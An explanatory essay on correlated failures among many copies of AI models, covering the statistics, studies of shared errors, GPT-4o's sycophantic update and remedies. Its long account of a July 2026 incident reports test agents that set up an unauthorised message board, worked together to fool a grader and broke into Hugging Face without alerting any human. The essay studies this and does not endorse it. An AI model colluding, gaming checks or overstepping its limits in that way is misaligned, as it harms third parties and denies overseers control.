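
Suppose a company runs N copies of a model. Each does one task a day and fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' failures. On average Np copies fail each day, whatever ρ is. The variance of that number is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Each copy adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs adds 2ρp(1 − p). The same sum over pairs gave N for soldiers in step and √N for soldiers out of step. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far a typical day is from the average.

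Every row of the table assumes 10,000 copies and an average failure rate of 1 per cent, which gives an average of 100 failures a day. The second row also assumes that the failure rate varies from day to day according to a beta distribution, a common choice for this purpose.

| Correlation ρ | Average | Standard deviation | What the days look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 | Between 80 and 120 failures on 19 days in 20 |
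| 0.01 | 100 | about 100 | Fewer than 10 on one day in ten, more than 500 on one day in 150 |
| 1 | 100 | about 995 | None on 99 days in 100, all 10,000 on the other |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between two copies, but 10,000 copies form about 50 million pairs. With that many, even a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance of the failure rate compared with independent copies. Adding more copies can't reduce the standard deviation of the failure rate below √(ρp(1 − p)), where ρ is the correlation and p is each copy's probability of failure. That limit is about one percentage point when ρ and p are both 0.01.

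In all three cases, someone who tests copies on separate occasions will measure a failure rate of 1 per cent, and a customer who uses one copy runs a 1 per cent risk. The difference matters to the people who have to deal with the failures. A team that can correct 300 mistakes a day would always cope in the first case. In the second it would fall behind on about one day in twenty, and in the third it would have nothing to correct for months and then face 10,000 mistakes at once. A bridge has a similar problem, because it has to carry its heaviest load, not just its average one.

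Knowing ρ as well as p still isn't enough to predict the worst day. Suppose that on one day in 10,000 some fault makes every copy fail, and that on all other days each copy fails independently with a probability of just under 1 per cent. The average is again 100, the standard deviation about 100 and ρ 0.01. But this company would see about 100 failures a day for roughly 27 years, with nothing in its records to warn it, and then every copy would fail on the same day.

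Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a general version of this point, that the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine how often a whole group fails together. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, but even the low end is above the prediction.

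### Many runs of one model on the same question

The value of ρ for real copies depends heavily on whether they are all doing the same task. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured it with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models, about 350 per model per question, and recorded how many powers of ten each answer was off by.

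Across all the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. When Fortuna and Bertalanič looked at one question at a time, the correlation was near zero, between −0.010 and 0.032. Both results are right because each answer's error combines the model's usual error on that question, which all its copies share, with random variation from sampling, which is different for every copy. The shared error made up about nine-tenths of the total variance.

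Averaging many answers gets rid of the scatter and leaves the shared error alone. Teams of thirty copies had a typical error only 1.7 per cent smaller than a single copy's. If the copies had scattered around the right answer, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. A common way of expressing this is the effective number of independent answers,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which for thirty answers at a correlation of 0.906 is 1.1.

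So ρ depends on both the model and the tasks people give it. If 10,000 copies all answer one question, they share the model's usual error on it, but if they answer 10,000 unrelated questions, the hard and easy ones balance out and the number of failures stays close to the average. Real use is presumably somewhere in between. If a tenth of the copies got the same question and the rest got unrelated ones, one pair in a hundred would share a question. With a correlation of 0.9 for those pairs, the average over all pairs would be about 0.009, close to the value in the middle row of the table. A piece of news or a new kind of fraudulent email could easily lead a tenth of the copies to get the same question.

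The models in that study were fairly small, and correlated error sizes are not quite the same as correlated failures, but runs of larger models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes trials in which agents, models that carry out a task in several steps using tools, attempted the same tasks repeatedly. For Anthropic's Sonnet, the correlation between runs was 0.78. It passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, and 12 of those every time. Its pass rate per attempt was 19.3 per cent. If that had been its chance on every task, it would have passed all five attempts on about one task in 4,000, instead of nearly one in seven.

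Runs of the same model still differ. On a set of 50 tasks in the same trials, the result changed between runs on 18 per cent of tasks for a GPT model and 46 per cent for Sonnet. Runs can differ on individual tasks even when their overall pass rates match. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini, working only from images of the screen, attempted 278 computer tasks twice and passed 52.5 per cent each time, but 17.3 per cent of the tasks had a different result the second time. Two unrelated runs with that pass rate would have differed on about half the tasks, so the correlation between these two runs is about 0.65.

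A model's judgements also tend to repeat. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared the work of pairs of agents, choosing one or calling a tie. Three separate runs all gave the same verdict in 76.3 per cent of cases. Three random verdicts would all match one time in nine (the paper gives one in three, which is the figure for two verdicts). *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings by one model, across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of ρ, no number of ratings can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones, so at 0.5 even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

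Engineers who want reliable agents usually treat variation between runs as a defect, and users who want the same result tomorrow as today have good reason to care about it too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's consistency on each task as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1 and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. But an agent that passes some tasks every time and fails the others every time has a perfect consistency score and also a ρ of 1. More consistency makes copies safer if it turns unreliable successes into certain ones, but it makes them fail together more often if it turns occasional failures into certain ones.

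### Open-ended requests

Copies tend to answer alike when a question has one right answer, so one might expect more variety when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by asking each of 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. They set sampling to allow plenty of randomness. They converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical.

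In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same nine words.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a score of 0.8 can't be called high without something to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed clearly different ideas in reply to the same request, and found that between 20 and 32 per cent of them also scored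 above 0.8. In their revised text, Jiang and colleagues describe their comparison as only a reference for the scale.

The objection shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. Pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. They chose this topic because the original study had used it, and it was one of the least varied of the twelve they tried. Neither team collected answers from people, so neither study shows whether human writers would have varied more. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues in a study described below, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

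Similar text is also a poor way to predict whether copies will fail alike. Ten thousand product descriptions that sound the same are dull, but they harm nobody unless the copies are making choices whose effects add up.

### Different models, same mistakes

If models from different companies also make the same mistakes, then the N in the formula covers more than one company's copies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used this measure because two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

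In one public set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33 per cent. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, and each factor added about seven percentage points in the second set. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

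In the same study, Kim and colleagues used models to rank job applicants for simulated firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of its list. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used one model that ranked everyone the same way each time, 75 per cent would get none, because all 20 firms would interview the same people.

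*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a different measure. Two independent models that are each 90 per cent accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance. The paper's measure, CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divides by the largest difference possible. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they agree completely. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, and it doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher scores.

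Both studies used models that are now out of date, but the pattern also appears in much newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for effective numbers, the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

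Most of the models compared in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) had closely matched errors over 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Claude and Gemini, the two models that performed best, was only 0.12, and neither model's errors were much like those of the rest. This runs against the trend of more accurate models making more similar errors, though 62 tasks is a small sample.

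Wrong official answers could also explain part of the trend, which would be less worrying. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their recorded errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that 5.5 per cent of their questions might have wrong official answers, but removing them made little difference. Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to a tenth of their labels, and the average correlation barely changed. However, both checks used weaker models, which make many real mistakes. A few faulty labels could matter much more for judges that are wrong only 8 per cent of the time.

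Long before language models, Knight and Leveson had several programmers write the same program separately, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failure. Writing programs separately therefore gives less protection against shared failures than it seems to, and copies of one model lack even that separation.

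### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally changed the behavior of every copy of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes endorsed harmful things they said. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* dates the update to 25 April, and OpenAI had withdrawn it by 29 April.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), also posted on its user forum, explains that the company had been adjusting the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI trains its models partly on signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The statement attributes the sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback and not fully allowing for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One user's approval of a compliment does no harm, but training combined many people's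 momentary preferences into a single set of weights, and every conversation then ran on those weights.

The users asked about unrelated subjects, and each copy flattered its user about that user's concerns, so the copies' answers differed. Unrelated questions keep copies' failures independent only while the model stays the same. Here the model changed, and the probability of a bad answer rose for every copy in the same few days.

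Over a longer period, a jump like this counts as correlation. Suppose a model fails on 0.5 per cent of tasks on 99 days out of 100, and a bad update raises the rate to 50 per cent on the other day. The average is still about 1 per cent, and on any one day the copies fail independently. But over the whole period ρ is about 0.25, and the bad day brings 5,000 failures. An operator who measured the correlation on an ordinary day would find none.

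A fault shared by every copy is also easier to notice than a fault in one, because many people encounter it at once. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users noticed the flattery very soon after the launch. OpenAI still had the earlier version, so it could correct every copy with one rollback. It also concluded that it should test for personality problems as seriously as for other safety risks.

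This is less reassuring for faults that are harder to notice. Gushing praise is easy to spot, but a slight tendency to misread a certain kind of medical scan would have reached just as many people through the same update, and no user would have had reason to complain. Similarly, both cables at Angers had rusted in the same wet lime, but the bridge looked excellent until one of them broke.

Withdrawing a model also affects every copy at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an insurer's view of AI, lists the retirement of a widely used model among the events that could change many businesses' risks at the same time. It also suggests that such losses would be limited because a provider usually maintains several families of models with different weaknesses. That helps if customers are spread across the families. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a small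 number of models now underpin applications in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one can spread to everything built on it.

### Christiano's argument

People worried that AI systems might all fail together before any of these measurements were made. Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two ways AI could go badly wrong without a single malicious machine taking over.

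In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, while they slowly lose things that are hard to measure. The second part is about sudden breakdown. Christiano argued that training can produce patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, as competition does in economies and ecosystems. A system with such a pattern would behave well as long as good behaviour was the best way to keep its influence, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the pattern.

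Meanwhile people would come to depend on such systems. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster would change the conditions under which many of them operate. Some would stop behaving as intended, which would make conditions stranger for the rest and cause more of them to fail. He called this a correlated automation failure and thought that society might reach a point where it could not recover from one.

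The argument depends on systems responding alike to the same shock, and the evidence that they do has become considerably stronger since 2019. Separately built models share many mistakes, and copies of one model share nearly all of theirs when they face the same question. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two very capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker ones from the same company. Christiano's shock also spreads from one system to another through the world they all act on, and that mechanism needs separate evidence.

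The argument also depends on systems seeking influence, and counts of wrong answers give almost no evidence about that, because a model that misjudges a quantity or picks the wrong option is simply mistaken. The same method cannot be extended to Christiano's case, because a correlation can only be estimated from failures that have happened. If a system behaves well in every test, its measured failure rate is zero and its ρ is undefined. The company that went 27 years without a bad day was in this position. A clean record would be expected whether or not the danger were real, so people who disagree about it will have to look for evidence in how models behave under new conditions.

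The GPT-4o update somewhat resembles what Christiano described, but it is closer to the first part of his essay than the second. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was seeking influence. The company had trained it towards something easy to measure, whether users immediately liked an answer, and got more of that than it wanted.

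## What happens when copies of one model act through a shared channel?

The copies of GPT-4o that flattered their users in April 2025 had no contact with one another, but copies that can read each other's messages can influence each other, as the soldiers at Angers may have done through the swaying deck. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI set up a message board without permission and used it to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

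### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the models would show their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, using one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data.

According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, so some were probably impossible. Many agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other through a shared internal service. The main message board started on the evening of 8 July. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

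The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out the hidden data without using the specified flaws. But they assumed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of some of the company's systems and copied private data and code.

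The assumption about the grader was wrong. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so METR's researchers gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It saw no sign that they lied, but couldn't rule it out. METR's counts of messages and agents are more reliable than its descriptions of motives.

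### What 700 out of 1,200 means

Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents, or 58 per cent, joined the attack. This may not mean that they were divided about it, because they used the board at quite different times. METR identified 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. That leaves between 170 and 220 participants among the other 670 or so agents, a quarter to a third of them.

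If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent of them used the board and no more than 3.5 per cent joined the attack. But agents that never found the board could not be influenced by it, so the 90 per cent figure is the best guide to how its readers behaved.

The total can't show whether the agents decided independently. If 1,200 agents had each joined independently with a probability of 58 per cent, the total would usually have been within 35 of 700, but agents that followed one another could have produced the same total. Correlation would show up as large differences between occasions, and this happened only once.

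The timing is better evidence. On the morning of 10 July, an agent posted Hugging Face login details it had found on the internet. By early the next morning, about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved in the attack. Then one agent announced that it had read files on a Hugging Face server, and the share rose rapidly to over 90 per cent. If the first fifth had joined over the nineteen hours between the two posts, reaching 90 per cent at that pace would have taken nearly three more days.

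The announcement worked partly like a drumbeat, because hundreds of agents could read it and respond without affecting it. If agents had responded only to the announcement, joining should have been fastest right after it appeared and slowed as fewer agents remained. If agents were also drawing each other in, joining should have sped up at first. METR put the busiest hour for joining three or four hours after the discovery. This only weakly suggests that the agents were influencing each other, because they didn't all check the board at the same time, which could also have delayed the peak.

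The agents took on different parts of the attack instead of acting in lockstep, and a few of them handed out work to the rest. One coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Soldiers do most harm to a bridge when they march in step, but a break-in goes faster if people try different things and share what they find. Many agents did stop at the same moment, at about half past one on 12 July, but METR thinks an outside process shut them down.

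### Were they alike because they were copies, or because they read the same board?

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack shared a model as well as a channel. They were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The best evidence for the common source is that agents set up new boards, without anyone suggesting it, after OpenAI erased the one they had been using in June. OpenAI erased it on 6 July while dealing with a security problem, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the following afternoon agents had set up a new board, and about five hours later another agent, which didn't know about that one, started the board that became the main one.

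The copies also had the same reasons to want a shared channel. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22 per cent that no model had ever solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its later review found that some agents had communicated through improvised channels during training, and that the training had reinforced this.

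Both influences shaped some of the board's conventions. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The idea then spread, and METR found an agent that looked at another agent's mailbox and explicitly decided to copy it. Copies of the same model with the same problem had come up with the same solution twice, but it became common because agents read the board.

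Agents also told each other what to do. METR traced a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received work from a single coordinator, directly or through other agents. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to run experiments for the group. One reluctant agent reasoned that "we should obey collective".

GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement shows that agents did not need identical weights to join in, although the two models came from the same company and may have had similar training. Identical weights may still have made communication easier. Agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, and METR suggests this may have been because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

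The agents' silence is harder to explain by either cause alone. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. If each of 1,300 agents had an independent one-in-200 chance of alerting a human, the chance of nobody doing so would have been about one in 700. Shared weights could explain this, because a reluctance to report in one copy would be present in all. But some agents saw no easy way to reach a human, and some took their concerns to the board instead.

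The agents sometimes used the board to restrain one another. One agent asked the others for permission to email a dataset's owner and request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, or deceiving someone to get access, and the first agent dropped the plan. METR also recorded one agent recognising the attack as malicious and refusing to take part. These cases were rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them.

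The copies' behaviour depends on their instructions as well as their shared weights. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models tried to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the system prompt and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Every agent in the July tests lacked that prompt, so its absence was another influence they shared.

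To find out how much each cause contributed, researchers would need to compare agents that could read each other's messages with agents that could not. They could use a simulated company as the target and give every group the same tasks and amount of time.

| Group | What the agents would have | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated copies | No contact with each other | How many would attack on their own |
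| Isolated copies with the news | One message saying that an attack had worked | How many more would join after a single announcement |
| Connected copies | A working message board | How much the copies' influence on each other adds |
| Connected agents from several models | The same board, with different weights | Whether copies influence each other more than strangers do |

If most isolated copies attacked, the board's main effect would be to help copies succeed. If few isolated copies attacked but most connected copies did, the board would have changed what the copies tried to do.

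Researchers would need many separate boards for this, because agents on the same board influence each other. By the formula for the effective number of independent answers, 1,200 agents with a correlation of 0.1 are worth only about ten independent ones. Twenty boards of 60 agents would be much more informative than one board of 1,200.

OpenAI may already have some of the data. Most of the agents it launched never found the board, so it could compare them with board users that had the same task and working time. METR can't make this comparison because its transcripts include only agents that used the board. Repeating the tests with the original model would be harder, since OpenAI has blocked access to it, including for its own researchers.

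### Which mistakes the agents corrected

The board also let the agents check each other's conclusions, and sometimes this worked. Some agents' computing environments kept restarting without warning. An early theory was that they lacked memory, but it lost support when agents that had been using very little memory reported restarts too. One agent confidently predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others soon pointed out that it was wrong.

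The mistake about the grader lasted much longer. The agents had based it on the same research paper about ExploitGym, so comparing their readings gave them no new information. An agent also stopped running once it handed in its work, so it couldn't come back to report whether it had passed. With the restarts, different agents had seen different things. Sharing information can correct an error if some agents have evidence against it, but if they all make the same inference from the same document, discussion may only make them more confident.

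This is why agreement among communicating copies is hard to interpret. Discussion, like averaging, can remove some of the random variation between copies but not the errors they share. An outsider might mistake their consensus for a well-tested conclusion.

### When copies want the same thing

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways groups of AI agents can fail into conflict, miscoordination and collusion. Copies can come into conflict if they work for people with opposing interests. In July, the copies mostly had the same aim, though some still overwrote each other's work. The incident was mainly collusion, which *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes as agents coordinating to get round safety constraints that apply to each of them.

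The same survey's claim that tests on single agents cannot predict hazards of this kind is only partly true of this incident. On 8 May, before there was any message board, a single OpenAI agent with an impossible task tried to reach outside resources that it was not allowed to use. Testing agents one at a time could have revealed that tendency, but not how much hundreds of them could achieve together.

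Miscoordination is a particular problem for copies that compete for a limited resource. Suppose 1,000 copies each have to choose one of two equally good servers. If they choose independently and at random, the difference between the two queues is typically about √1,000, or 32. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two choices, the formula used earlier for soldiers' footsteps gives

√(1,000 + 1,000 × 999 × 0.1) ≈ 318.

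If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all 1,000 join the same queue.

Letting the copies see the queues can make this better or worse. If all 1,000 look at once and each sensibly chooses the shorter queue, they all go to the same server, and next time they may all switch to the other. If they choose one after another and the display updates after each choice, the queues never differ by more than one, and if it updates after every fifty choices, they never differ by more than fifty. The three cases differ only in how old the copies' information is.

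Markets can produce the same crowding even if the buyers never communicate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI agents bought meals or building work for customers from agents representing businesses. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 and 300. The researchers ran each experiment five times. The buying agents could search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay, and had instructions to find everything the customer wanted at the lowest price.

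The buyers strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The most even split came when GPT-4.1 bought building work, but the first offer still won 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Without this bias, three equally good sellers would each have expected a third of the sales.

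One buyer with this habit sometimes misses a better deal. If thousands of buyers have it, the fastest seller gets most of the market, and the others have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve what they sell. This effect on sellers is an inference, because the simulated sellers did not learn from one round to the next. The study also didn't compare markets of identical buyers with mixed ones, but every model tested had the same preference, so mixing them might not have reduced the crowding much.

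### When the output of copies becomes training data

Reading a message board changes what a copy does next, but not its weights. Companies also train models on text written by other models, and that influence can last longer.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied an odd form of this, which they called subliminal learning. In one example described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats, and the student sometimes became obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when both models started from the same weights, but not when the starting weights differed.

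A short calculation helps explain why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Let d be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. Training the student to match them moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is |Jd|², which can't be negative, so matching the teacher on any subject, even number sequences, tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's. A student that started from other weights has a different J, so the overlap could be negative.

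The calculation assumes small changes and a trait that is in the teacher's weights, so it applies only loosely to a teacher that got its trait from a prompt. The effect may also be narrower than it first seemed. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small set of adjustments to them. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

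The same risk exists in a more ordinary form if the text openly shows the behaviour. METR did not investigate whether the research model behind the July attack might have generated training data for OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later stopped all work on that model and others derived from it. The research model had been in training while earlier agents were using an unauthorised message board, so some of what those agents learned to do had probably become part of the weights that every copy shared in July.

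## What would breaking step mean for AI copies, and where does the comparison fail?

OpenAI responded to the July 2026 attack by blocking access to the research model behind it. Armies could likewise have avoided weak bridges, but they needed to cross rivers, and breaking step was an easy way to do it. Companies that want to keep running thousands of copies of a model also need easy precautions.

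Nobody seems to have compared soldiers on bridges with copies of an AI model before. The nearest precedent comes from economists who study financial crises. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics uses the Millennium Bridge to illustrate how a crisis starts. Normally the same event leads some traders to buy and others to sell, and their trades cancel out. In a crisis, one trader's distress makes others act in ways that spread it. The economist Hyun Song Shin made the same comparison in a passage reproduced by the blog Archive Reading Room (2023), and contrasted the bridge with a platoon marching in lockstep. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, argued that shocks that arise and grow inside a market do more damage than shocks from outside. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) applied similar reasoning to AI, and expect its rapid responses to make future financial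 crises more intense.

### More random sampling

When soldiers break step, their feet land at random times. For copies of an AI model, the obvious counterpart is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives "yes" 70 per cent and "no" 30 per cent, a temperature of 2 changes this to about 60 and 40. Higher temperatures bring both closer to 50 per cent, but "yes" always remains more likely. A model that is 99.9 per cent sure of a wrong answer will still give it about 97 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2.

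*How I tried to build a crowd of AIs* (Simply Curious, 2026) describes a blogger's informal attempt to make copies of a model think differently. Raising the temperature left the copies thinking alike, and larger changes to the model's parameters made them differ only by making them worse. One person's trial is weak evidence, but it agrees with the arithmetic and with Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that copies scatter around the model's usual error.

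Extra randomness can lower the measured correlation between copies' errors while raising the error rate. Suppose a model always fails on a tenth of questions and always succeeds on the rest, so the correlation ρ is 1. If more randomness lets it get the hard questions right one time in five but makes it fail on the easy ones one time in twenty, the correlation falls to 0.46, but the error rate rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. About four-fifths of the copies still fail on each hard question, so a majority vote still gets those questions wrong.

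Soldiers lose nothing by breaking step because it doesn't matter exactly when each foot lands. Likewise, random choice works very well when copies of a model are choosing between two equally good servers, but it helps little with questions that have a right answer.

### Random timing

Computer networks have had a problem much closer to marching in step. Routers, which pass traffic across a network, regularly send each other messages about the routes they know. In 1988, Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson noticed that the routers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, which each sent a message every two minutes, were all sending at the same moment within hours of a restart. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994), the journal version of a 1993 paper, they worked out how this could happen.

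In their model, a router takes 0.11 seconds to process each message and resets its timer only when it has finished. The timer runs for 121 seconds on average, varying randomly by up to 0.1 seconds either way. If two routers' timers run out within 0.11 seconds of each other, each has to process the other's message as well as its own, so they finish and reset their timers together. The extra work makes the pair's cycle longer than a lone router's, so the pair falls a little further behind the others every round until it overlaps with the next router, which then joins it. A bigger cluster has an even longer cycle, so the remaining routers join it faster.

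With these figures, a pair slips back by about 0.08 seconds a round. Twenty evenly spaced routers are about six seconds apart, so the pair would reach the next router in under three hours. Floyd and Jacobson estimated the processing time only roughly, but the result fits what they saw at Berkeley.

A cluster loses a member if one router's timer runs out early enough for it to finish its own message before any other timer expires. If Tc is the processing time and Tr the largest random variation either way, the chance of this in one round, for a cluster of N routers, is

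(1 − Tc/2Tr)^N.

The table applies this to a cluster of twenty.

| Random variation in the timer | Chance of losing a router in one round | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds either way | 1 in 8.6 million | About 34 years |
| 0.3 seconds either way | 1 in 57 | About 2 hours |
| 1.1 seconds either way | 1 in 3 | About 6 minutes |
| 60.5 seconds either way | 98 in 100 | About 2 minutes |

Floyd and Jacobson concluded that a random variation of at least ten times the processing time breaks up clusters quickly. A simpler rule is to draw each wait at random from between half and one and a half times the usual period. They also found that the change from disorder to lockstep is abrupt, so adding one router can put every router in step. They estimated that this happens at about nine routers with a variation of 0.11 seconds, and at about 22 with 0.3 seconds. Small random variations also bring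 the first two routers together, so a little randomness may give no protection.

Operators can use the same remedy for copies of a model with almost no downside. If 10,000 copies start a job at midnight and all call a service that can handle 100 requests a second, the last one waits 100 seconds. Spreading the starts over ten minutes reduces the load to about 17 requests a second, and the average copy starts five minutes late. Restarts after a failure also need to be spread out. Floyd and Jacobson describe computers that fell into step because they had all been waiting for the same file server to recover.

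Random timing keeps the copies from overloading a shared system, but it doesn't change what they do. If 10,000 copies are all going to make the same wrong payment at midnight, spreading them over ten minutes still results in 10,000 wrong payments by ten past. Spreading them over a week would give someone time to notice the first few hundred before the rest go out.

### Staggered updates

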